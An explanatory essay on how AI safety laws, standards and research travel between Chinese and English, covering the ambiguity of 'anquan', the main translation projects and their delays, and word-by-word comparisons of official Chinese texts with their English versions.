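# Language barriers between Chinese and Western AI safety communities

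## Why AI safety documents need translating, and what can go wrong

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to strengthening the *anquan* (安全) supervision of artificial intelligence. *Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose one. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "security supervision", while *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, uses "safety oversight".

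AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems, especially the most capable ones, from doing serious harm. Chinese and American companies build most of the leading systems, so people working on safety in either country have reason to follow the other country's laws and its companies' promises. Few Western readers know Chinese, so most depend on translations, summaries and a fairly small number of intermediaries, the people and organisations that select, translate or explain one side's documents for the other. Chinese readers depend on similar channels for Western material, though less heavily for research papers.

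### One Chinese word for two English ones

Engineers who write in English distinguish safety from security. Safety means protecting people and the world from harm that a system causes, including by accident, while security means protecting a system, a state or an asset from attackers and misuse. If a self-driving car's camera cannot make out a pedestrian in low sun and the car drives on, that is a safety failure, even if nobody intended it. If someone breaks into the car's software and disables the brakes, that is a security failure, which will probably lead to a safety failure as well.

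*此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, borrows a rule of thumb for distinguishing safety from security. Under this rule, safety concerns whether the system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. Safety engineers therefore study hazards and failure rates, while security engineers model attackers and try to break in.

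Zhao stresses that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security well. In some compounds, context makes the meaning of *anquan* clear, as in *gongneng anquan* (functional safety) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity). But *anquan* is ambiguous when it stands alone or is combined with the name of a newer field, as in *rengong zhineng anquan*, which is used for both "AI safety" and "AI security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a turn towards national security and crime, but the usual Chinese translations of the two names are identical. Translators working from Chinese into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", even though the Chinese writer may never have made that choice.

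Zhao uses a hypothetical case to argue that using *anquan* for both safety and security can cause harm. A carmaker claims that its vehicle has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker could invalidate that claim by secretly installing a software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never request an analysis of attackers. Zhao reports no real review that failed this way, so the mechanism is plausible but not yet demonstrated. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保), which suggests guarding and protection, for security in new technical writing, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

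English translators have improvised when choosing between "safety" and "security". CSET's translator of a draft Chinese AI law chose case by case and said so in a footnote. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open. Article 20 is ambiguous because the clause is part of a cybersecurity law, which favours "security", but the same sentence also covers ethical norms and risk monitoring, which favour "safety". Analysts disagree about which sense dominates in Chinese AI policy as a whole.

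### Who reads what

Western readers of these documents include AI laboratories, safety researchers, officials and journalists. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) compiled laws, standards, speeches and think-tank studies in *China x AI Reference list* for people in AI safety who want to learn about China, most of whom they expected could not read Chinese easily. Laboratory leaders also draw conclusions from this material. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that belief. Its main example is a December 2024 pledge on AI anquan that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies released in Chinese and English.

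Chinese computer scientists can mostly read Western safety research in the original. According to Sheehan, their technical papers on safety often build on work from Western universities, and some of the most senior scientists have co-written papers and joint statements with Western colleagues. Senior scientists in China also sit on government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, so some of what they read presumably reaches officials without a translator. Journalists and the wider public, however, mostly encounter Western essays on AI risk through Chinese retellings.

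Chinese national standards have no comparably easy route into English. The country's main standard for public chatbots and similar services, which CSET translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. DeepSeek and units of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it. American labs that want to know how their Chinese competitors test their models have a reason to read it.

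### Three ways across

Official translations are often written for a different audience than the original, but their authority can lead readers to treat the two as the same text, since both come from the same body. In February 2025 China launched what it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, under the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also prints the Chinese name, which translates more literally as "China AI Development and Anquan Research Network". The Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a research network rather than an association.

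Bell (2022), in *‘Translators and traitors’*, gives reasons why such gaps open up in Chinese foreign ministry statements. Translators often work from edited paraphrases of what an official said, and the Chinese version is aimed more at readers at home. Bell also suggests that the English version may be closer to what diplomats actually told their counterparts, because it is written with less concern for image at home. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* quotes US Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling Beijing's English versions "never right" and telling analysts to go to the Chinese. Analysts may have to read Article 20 in Chinese, since NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page that follows the law through China's legislature, lists the current text as "Chinese only".

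Readers of a third-party translation, such as one by a university centre or a newsletter, may take the translator's judgement for the author's. The drafters of the chatbot standard used "security requirements" in their own English title. CSET changed "security" to "safety", explaining in a footnote that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, rather than deliberate abuse. CSET does use "security" where the standard covers auditing code for vulnerabilities. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, had used "security" throughout its account of the standard's 2024 predecessor. Both choices are defensible, but people who quote CSET's translation may leave out the footnote explaining its choice.

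Third-party translations also arrive late. The chatbot standard took effect on 1 November 2025, but CSET did not finish translating it until 28 May 2026. Until then, English readers had CSET's translation of a 2024 draft, which lacked much of the final text's detail on keeping personal and copyrighted material out of training data. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* records a longer gap for China's guidelines on AI standards, which were published in July 2024 and translated in October 2025.

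Machine translation removes the delay. NIAID, a US government health institute, hosts a Google translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, which has "safety supervision" in Article 20. The program seems to have worked line by line, because the phrase that CSET translates as "improves AI ethical norms" is split into "improving artificial intelligence" and, on another line, "Intelligent ethical guidelines". Better software fixes such errors. Wagner and colleagues worry instead that machine translation cannot show a reader why a particular word matters in the Communist Party's vocabulary. Even a fluent program has to choose one English word for anquan unless somebody asks it for a note. Publishers now use these tools on their own work. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) is an AI-generated English version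 of a Chinese news report, with a notice that the Chinese version prevails wherever the two differ.

Summarising is the quickest way to bring a document into English, but it leaves out the most. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) accurately covers Article 20 in three sentences, saying that the state will support research and algorithms, build up data resources and computing power, and encourage the use of AI in cyber defence. But it omits the ethical norms, the risk monitoring and the anquan supervision, so a reader would think the clause was written purely to promote AI. Brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions, since *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, spends about as few words on the clause and keeps "ethical standards and safety supervision". For some documents, English readers may find little besides a summary.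 In *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official Chinese documents running up to October 2026, zh-ai-community provides plain-English summaries of those it cannot find in translation.

### Four kinds of loss

The losses along these routes are of four kinds, and they need different remedies.

- A wrong word. A 2020 US State Department report turned Xi Jinping's "win the advantage" into "have the dominant position", as Johnston, in *Translation Matters*, showed.
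- A word with no single equivalent. For anquan in Article 20, "safety" and "security" are both correct and both incomplete.
- An omitted passage. Xi's speech at the 2016 G20 summit described the problems of the international environment in detail in Chinese, and Mokry, in *What’s Lost in Translation?*, found no such description in the official English.
- Missing knowledge of how much authority a document has. A text with the title "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China" turns out to be a proposal by legal scholars.

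A second translator will usually catch a wrong word, comparing the two versions will reveal an omission, and a note can explain a word that has no equivalent. A document's authority is harder to convey, because even a flawless translation of the text does not show it. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* introduces the scholars' text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", and adds that legal academics have passed it around. The subtitle marks it as a draft for suggestions from scholars, but a hurried reader could easily think that the government had written it. Wagner and colleagues warn that this proposal and a rival one are both unofficial, and that the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include drafting an AI law. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation of the rival text,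 includes the words "unofficial scholars' draft" in its opening note, and little more is needed to prevent the confusion.

Sheehan gives a subtler case, in which two statements look alike in English but differ in authority. In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". This was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Party leadership. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same words, which gave the principle the leadership's endorsement.

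### What the evidence can show

Some researchers count the differences between originals and translations. Mokry compared selected passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English versions, and found differences in more than half of the documents. Such a comparison shows how often the versions differ and in which direction, but not why the translators made the changes, which Mokry leaves open, or whether the changes misled any reader. Her documents concern foreign policy and predate ChatGPT, so the rates may not apply to AI documents.

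Others follow a single phrase. Johnston traced Xi's "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future" through Chinese newspapers and the website of the Party's training school, and found writers applying it to everything from the development of Hunan province to the failings of lazy young officials. This is strong evidence against "dominant position" as a translation, but not evidence that China lacks such an ambition. Johnston claims only that the phrase supports no particular inference about long-term goals. Close readings of anquan have the same limit. They can establish what the word can mean in a sentence, but often not what the drafters intended by it.

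Parallel glossaries, in which experts from each country separately define the same terms, avoid the problem of careless translation because each side chose its own wording deliberately. But they record the views of a small group of specialists, and a regulator may use the terms quite differently. Studies of media coverage compare a foreign essay with the articles that retell it. They can show which arguments the articles keep, but finding out what readers then believed would take a survey.

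Case histories, which trace a misreading to its consequences, are the most vivid evidence but also the most selective. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, a republished newspaper report from October 2025, describes a study in which analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, faulted several prominent China specialists for choosing harsher English than the Chinese warranted. One had written "offensive moves" for *xianshouqi*, a board-game term that the analysts would translate as "taking the initiative". Cases like this come to light because somebody noticed a mistake and thought it mattered. Successful translations and unnoticed errors don't get written up, so a collection of cases doesn't show how common misreadings are. Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether the translation changed anyone's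 mind or only gave someone a quotation to support what they already believed.

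## Translation projects and the people who explain each side to the other

A few small projects supply much of the Chinese writing on AI that English readers see. The volunteer-compiled *China x AI Reference list* cites DigiChina, ChinAI, CSET, Concordia AI, ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs on topic after topic. Several of these depend on one or two people.

### Who translates, and who pays

DigiChina started in July 2017 as an informal effort by scholars and analysts to explain Chinese technology policy to people who can't read Chinese. That month, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to bring Chinese AI to a "world-leading level" by 2030. DigiChina published the first complete English translation that year. Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center, coordinated the effort and is now editor-in-chief.

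In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, Hwang announced a $250,000 grant to DigiChina from a fund linked to MIT and Harvard. He argued that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", without the primary sources. DigiChina's translators were volunteers at the time. In June 2019 DigiChina became a joint project of Stanford University and New America, a Washington think tank. The Ford Foundation later gave it enough money to "keep the lights on for two years", Webster said in Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. By then more than 40 people had contributed to over 80 translations and analyses.

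DigiChina may not translate much anymore. In June 2026 the newest item on its homepage was six months old, and most of the items there were analysis, including a piece on how Chinese writers talk about "agentic AI". Journalists still go to Webster for explanations. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* is an interview with him from just after he returned from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

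ChinAI is a newsletter of translated Chinese articles by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He is betting that on many questions about Chinese AI "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", as he writes in the newsletter. Everyone gets the same issues, and readers who can afford a subscription pay for those who can't. That income goes up and down, and one issue opened by mentioning "a bit of a lull in paid subscriptions".

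Readers also choose some of what Ding translates. Every couple of months he describes a batch of recent Chinese articles (ten in *ChinAI #365*) and holds a vote. In one vote, readers overwhelmingly chose a long report on AI anquan governance from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. ChinAI headed the report "AI Safety/Security". Ding published almost every week in the spring of 2026 and reached issue 365 that summer.

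CSET, the Georgetown centre, has had far larger grants, though translation is only one part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a founding grant of $55 million under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. A further $42 million took CSET's total funding past $100 million. Ben Murphy, its translation manager, joined after 14 years at the CIA, where his jobs included linguist and translation manager (CSET, *Ben Murphy*). For CSET, the contractor Etcetera Language Group translated *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the national chatbot standard that followed, and Murphy edited both translations.

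CSET translates documents on topics well beyond safety. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest covering May to July, lists new CSET translations of a draft policy on training datasets and a plan for AI in schools. Anyone can use a web form to ask CSET to translate a document.

Concordia AI works from Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, described its work in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Concordia sits on Chinese committees that write AI safety standards, helps Chinese laboratories develop safety practices, and explains Chinese developments to people abroad. Tse calls it an independent social enterprise, a term that doesn't specify who funds it. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad published the 31st brief in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 29 October 2026, and the latest edition of Concordia's report on the state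 of AI safety in China came out that July.

Concordia's reports reach influential people in the West. Tse shared the 2023 edition with other attendees at that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, and Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Few other English-language guides have Concordia's first-hand knowledge of the standards process, but its involvement may also give it a reason to soften its criticism of rules it helped shape.

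ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider founded and edits with a staff of four, publishes more analysis and interviews than translations. It published throughout 2026. It lists past grants from Anthropic, the Washington think tank CSIS and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has also funded CSET. It also takes corporate sponsors, and it claims in a pitch to advertisers that "thousands of senior government officials" rely on it. Its best-known translation is probably of an interview by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr with Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, the English version came out in November 2024, two months before most Western readers had heard of the company.

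Patrick Zhang runs the newsletter Geopolitechs as a personal project. He says in *About Geotechnopolitics* that he spent 11 years in China's foreign ministry, where he led international negotiations on rules for cyberspace, and now works for a global technology company. He shares articles by Chinese academics, such as a law professor's defence of China's rules for labelling AI-generated content, along with his own accounts of new regulations and Politburo meetings. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 215 issues by mid-2026, all free.

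zh-ai-community's index of official documents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is also still active but incomplete. It has versions 1.0 and 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework but not 2.0, and it lacks the final chatbot standard. Only two of the 40 documents are tagged "Safety", and version 3.0 of the framework is not one of them. A reader who filtered by that tag would miss most of what China has issued on AI safety.

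### How long a document takes to reach English

CSET's list of translated AI safety standards gives two dates for each document, so anyone can work out the delay. China published its guidelines for AI standards on 2 July 2024, and CSET translated them on 1 October 2025. From July to July is 365 days, and from 2 July to 1 October is another 91, which makes 456 days, or 15 months. The same sum for all five entries that CSET lists gives this:

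| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 days |
| Basic requirements for generative AI, technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 days |
| Basic requirements for generative AI, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 days |
| Data labelling, draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 days |
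| Training data, draft national standard | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 days |

The median is 456 days. The 35-day case suggests that CSET can work fast on a document it considers urgent, though CSET doesn't explain how it decides which documents to take first.

Late publication in China caused part of the delay. China issued the final chatbot standard on 25 April 2025 but did not put the text online until 30 June, so the public could not read it in any language for the first 66 of the 398 days before CSET had an English version. China also issued the final versions of the two data standards in April 2025, but by 19 December CSET had still not found a public copy of either. CSET's English translations of the drafts appeared that autumn, about six months after the final versions had replaced them.

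China's rules for ethics reviews of AI research were also translated late. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, the draft came out in English after China had released a final trial version in April 2026, and CSET was then translating that version. The superseded draft still shows how the regulators were thinking, but readers can't rely on it to learn what Chinese companies must do today.

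CSET was often quicker a few years ago. In its earlier list of seven Chinese white papers on the AI industry, the delay between publication and translation ranged from 47 to 839 days, with a median of 71. The 839-day figure is misleading because that paper came out in January 2018, a year before CSET received its founding grant. The two lists are too short, and their documents too different, to prove a slowdown. Both leave out documents that CSET never translated, so the typical wait for a Chinese text is longer than either list suggests.

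Summaries arrive much sooner than translations. China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, and Concordia's newsletter covered it nine days later. The newsletter took 13 days to cover the export controls that China proposed on 16 October. An English reader can therefore learn Concordia's interpretation of a document within two weeks, but may wait a year for a translation to check it against.

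### What Chinese institutions publish in English, and what governments keep for themselves

Western researchers can read much of China's technical work without a translator. Chinese companies generally present their methods in English at international conferences, as The Cognitive Revolution's host points out. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia on an English-language framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, and Concordia staff contributed to a companion report on tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Some policy writing is also published in English. Fudan University's centre for AI governance has published an English-language history of American export controls, and China's foreign ministry issues English versions of its main diplomatic texts.

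Senior scientists' statements to audiences at home are harder to find in English. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese sources to describe the views of three of them: Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Many of these sources are speeches at events in China that nobody promoted abroad. Logogram takes this as evidence of sincerity, because scientists who only wanted to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to discuss AI risk in Chinese with Chinese audiences. The argument doesn't rule out other motives, and Logogram itself suggests that some experts may just want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. Still, it means that English readers are least likely to see some of the statements most useful for judging sincerity.

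Governments have their own translators, but outsiders see little of what they produce. Murphy's career shows that the CIA employs linguists and translation managers, but not how much Chinese material on AI safety they cover or whether their work reaches the officials who deal with AI. Public bodies also make do with freely available translations. A US health institute, for example, posted Google's translation of the Cybersecurity Law. In Webster's view, anyone who reads Chinese can find a good deal of China's technology policy in public, though he recalled hearing people in Washington say that it is all secret.

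### From English into Chinese

English-language news about AI risk can reach Chinese readers within days. On 8 September 2026, the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online, a state media site, carried the Global Times's Chinese account on the morning of 10 September. A day later, Cowhig (2026) translated that account back into English in *2026*, a post on his translation blog. A short news story is far easier to translate than a national standard, so this example is little evidence of how quickly longer documents reach readers in the other language.

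Specialists get more from people who have worked in both countries. Tse started in AI at Tsinghua, became an affiliate of an AI governance centre that began at Oxford, and consulted for OpenAI around 2019 on the release of its early language models. He then returned to Beijing, where he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He now advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States before taking over Shanghai AI Laboratory. Kwan Yee Ng is a programme manager at Concordia, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng previously worked with a professor at Peking University and is a writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced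 AI, an expert review that some 30 countries support.

In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited that review in an essay on relations with the United States and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of fast-growing capabilities. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay alongside other Chinese expert views. Two of the three scholars named in that summary work at the same Tsinghua centre, which holds a long-running dialogue with Brookings. One of them, Xiao Qian, suggested that the two governments discuss terminology as well as incidents and tests.

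Some American analysts distrust these go-betweens. In April 2026 two Chinese AI experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes both as active in Beijing's governance efforts and treats the event as part of a diplomatic campaign. It is reasonable to ask about a speaker's official ties, but a Chinese expert with none would probably know less about what the government intends, so excluding everyone who has them would leave Americans with weaker sources. A sceptical listener would do better to compare what the experts say in English with what they publish at home, which requires someone who can read Chinese.

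### Who reads whose language

People in the field often say that Chinese experts read English far more than Western experts read Chinese. This is very likely true, but the evidence is indirect. Testing it properly would require a survey of what researchers and officials on both sides read and in which language, and none of the sources that repeat the claim includes one.

Logogram reports that many Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, follow the English-language debate on X and other international platforms. Huang signed the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. A 2021 paper he co-wrote sorts the dangers of advanced AI into three groups that roughly match earlier Western classifications. The similarity seems to come from reading Western work, though two groups of engineers could have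 arrived at similar lists independently.

On the Western side, the reading list's compilers assumed an audience with little Chinese. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, cites Reuters, the Carnegie Endowment and the foreign ministry's English texts in a run of footnotes. Authors often cite English versions for their readers' sake, so this is only weak evidence about what they can read themselves. The Cognitive Revolution's host had recently taken part in discussions at a Berkeley conference where people, including technical staff at leading AI companies, took it as given that China will never slow down, or even that it doesn't care about AI safety. Logogram also complains that people who can't read Chinese sometimes assume there is no Chinese conversation about AI risk. Both observations concern people's beliefs, and someone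 could read many Chinese documents and still believe that China won't slow down.

Citation counts do not measure how well Western researchers read Chinese. Chinese laboratories publish in English, so an American engineer can cite dozens of their papers without knowing any Chinese. The imbalance in language skills matters most for Chinese laws, standards and domestic speeches, which often have no English original.

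Reading English and following the Western debate closely doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the West. In mid-2025 Huang, a senior scientist who had signed the open letter, claimed that it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models after the letter.

### A small circle of translators

Many of the people behind these projects contribute to more than one. Wagner, who writes Concordia's newsletter, also helped compile the reading list. Saad Siddiqui, who compiled it with him, has written comparisons for ChinAI of Chinese draft laws and standards. Ding commented on drafts of the list and recommended it to his subscribers, as he had recommended Concordia's report. Jason Zhou also commented on the list. DigiChina's page *Jason Zhou* describes him as a senior manager at Concordia who also writes for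 DigiChina.

Small fields normally work this way, and it has advantages, since people who know each other can catch each other's mistakes. But the same few people have shaped Concordia's account, ChinAI and the reading list, so a reader who checks the first against the other two may wrongly think that three independent sources agree.

Translators' word choices can also spread without the footnotes that explain them, and one document can end up with two English names. CSET calls the February 2024 requirements for generative AI "Basic Safety Requirements", while zh-ai-community lists them as "Basic security requirements", so a search for one title may miss the other.

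Choosing what to translate affects readers even more, because they can't notice the absence of a document they have never heard of. CSIS publishes the selection criteria for its Interpret: China project, which include who wrote a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument. ChinAI's votes are also open, but they favour subjects that Ding's subscribers already care about. Concordia selects documents about safety for its newsletter, so a person who read nothing else could easily overestimate how much of China's AI debate is about safety.

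Small teams also have to delay some work to finish other work. In autumn 2023, Concordia AI delayed an issue of its newsletter while it finished its first report on AI safety in China, according to its *AI Safety in China #4*. The delayed issue had to cover both China's final rules on ethics reviews and its attendance at the British summit.

AI tools may help more information pass between the two communities. An AI agent does most of the work on Tony Peng's weekly digest of Chinese AI news, and Peng checks and edits its drafts. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) counted 132 stories for one holiday week in October 2026, 68 of them in Chinese, far more than one person could translate by hand. Machine translation now produces rough versions with little effort, so more of the work is choosing what deserves attention. Peng's agent starts from what news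 outlets have reported, so it would probably miss a technical standard that no journalist had written about.

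## Official Chinese texts compared with their English versions

The Chinese government writes its own English versions of many important statements, and they don't always match the Chinese. Finding out how often and in what way they differ takes someone who can read both versions.

### Mokry's comparison of 91 documents

*What is Lost in Translation?* (Mokry 2022), a research note in the journal Foreign Policy Analysis, compares passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English versions. The passages cover how the Chinese government sees the world, what it wants from its foreign policy and how it plans to achieve it. The documents range from reports to Communist Party congresses, the most authoritative texts in the Chinese system, to policy papers and speeches by Xi Jinping and his foreign ministers.

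Mokry sorted the differences into three classes:

- A minor difference leaves the meaning intact. For example, the Chinese has "international situation" where the English has "world".
- A difference in degree keeps the basic meaning but changes its strength. In the report to the 2017 Party congress, the Chinese phrase means "push forward the establishment of a community of shared future for mankind", while the official English begins simply with "build".
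- A substantive difference changes the meaning. A 2019 policy paper puts the United Nations at the core of the "current global governance system" in Chinese, and the English leaves out "current".

Sorting differences this way takes judgement. Mokry presumably counts the omission of "current" as substantive, though it is only one adjective, because the word hints that the system could change. The congress example is also debatable. Mokry finds that the Chinese versions tend to have the stronger verbs, but many English readers would take "build" as a firmer commitment than "push forward the establishment of".

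More than half of the documents differed from their English versions somewhere in the selected passages, and almost half had at least one substantive difference or difference in degree. Mokry judged that 91 percent of the substantive differences and 68 percent of the differences in degree changed the intention China was signalling. In 70 percent of the substantive differences, the Chinese version signalled more ambition at odds with existing international norms and rules. In the Chinese version of the 2017 congress report, for instance, China is accelerating the transformation of the global governance system, while in the English version it has only encouraged the system's "evolution".

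These percentages are shares of the differences Mokry found, not of all the sentences she read. Slightly more than half of the documents had only minor differences or none. Many of the substantive differences are details that appear only in the Chinese. Some of these look harmless, such as lists of areas for cooperation, but others matter more. For example, in a 2015 speech to a summit with Latin American countries, Xi described at length how developing countries had grown stronger and changed the international distribution of power, and the English version leaves out those details.

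The differences cluster in certain kinds of document. Every Party congress report had some, averaging three differences in degree each, but the Party holds a congress only once every five years, so the sample can include only one or two reports. Most of the speeches that Xi and the foreign ministers gave in China had no differences. This counts against the idea that translators routinely hide what Chinese leaders tell Chinese audiences, because if they did, the domestic speeches should have needed the most editing. But the government may publish English versions mainly of the domestic speeches it is happy for foreigners to read.

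Minor differences fell from about two per document in 2013 to almost none by 2019, while substantive differences rose until 2014, declined until 2017 and jumped in 2019. But 91 documents over seven years is an average of only 13 a year, so one or two heavily edited texts could have produced the 2019 jump.

Mokry classified the differences herself, and another researcher might have classified some of them differently. She has published the statements and an overview of the differences as a dataset, so others can check her work. Her documents stop in 2019 and concern only foreign policy. The foreign ministry's own translators put them into English. These translators are graduates of top universities and usually Party members, and one has written that they weigh every word repeatedly. Other bodies translate China's AI documents, for other readers.

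Third-party translations may distort differently. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a forthcoming study, examines 335 Chinese texts and their English translations from Interpret: China, the CSIS translation project. It attributes the project's influence on readers' picture of China more to the choice of texts than to systematic differences in wording. If that is right, comparing a document's two versions is a good check on an official translation but reveals much less of the slant of an archive like Interpret: China.

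### An AI framework in two languages

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a good document for trying Mokry's method because it has an official English version and foreigners read it. The standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the Chinese and the English in one file, so English readers didn't have the long wait they often have for Chinese standards. Version 2.0 also came out in both languages, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* shows.

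The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards. The framework may still have more influence than its voluntary status suggests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses the committee's annual updates to maintain its influence over AI policy.

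The table applies Mokry's three classes to the title and some of the headings of version 3.0.

| Part of the framework | Chinese, word for word | Official English | Class of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI *anquan* governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | Degree |
| Principle 1.1 | Inclusive and prudent, ensure *anquan* | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety | Minor, arguably substantive |
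| Principle 1.5 | Trustworthy application, prevent loss of control | Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | Degree |
| Risks to society at large | Derived *anquan* risks | "Secondary safety risks" in one chapter, "derivative safety risks" in the next | Minor, or degree if "secondary" suggests a lower rank |
| Supervised trials of new products | Flexible, dynamic, controllable sandbox supervision environment | A flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism | Minor |

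The translators used "safety" for *anquan* in all 21 headings where the word appears in the Chinese table of contents. The only "security" on the English cover or in the contents is part of "Cybersecurity", in the committee's name. The committee used both "safety" and "security" in its English version of the principles in the 2024 edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

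However, much of the material under those "safety" headings is about security. The Chinese text covers poisoned training data, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and back doors in chips. One entry accuses "certain countries" of using export controls and other coercive measures to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. The English version puts this entry under "Inherent safety risks of AI". Few English speakers would describe another government's export controls that way, and someone who read only the headings would not know the complaint was there. The difference in the title is therefore one of degree, since "safety" accurately describes only part of the document.

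The framework divides risks into those that arise inside AI systems, those that arise when people use them, and wider effects on society, which the Chinese text calls *yansheng* (衍生), meaning derived or spawned. The English contents page translates this word as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. Both translations are possible, but "secondary" can also mean "less important". The Chinese text puts the possibility that AI escapes human control in this category, so a reader skimming the English might wrongly conclude that the drafters rank that danger low. The inconsistency probably reflects haste rather than a change of policy, since the same page also misspells "management".

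The verbs are harder to compare, because the Chinese headings for the principles are pairs of short phrases with no connecting words. English grammar requires more words, and the ones the translators added affect the meaning. "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety" makes tolerance of new technology a means to safety. In the Chinese paragraph under that heading, the two are separate demands, and regulators should both leave room for new products to make mistakes and act promptly against serious risks. In Principle 1.5, the translators added "ensuring", which makes the English stronger than the Chinese.

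They had made the same addition in version 2.0, judging by bilingual extracts published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. The extracts also contain *tuidong* (推动), a verb that Mokry translates as "push forward" and that the English version of the 2017 congress report omits. In version 2.0 the translators kept it, writing "We drive the establishment of" principles for trustworthy AI.

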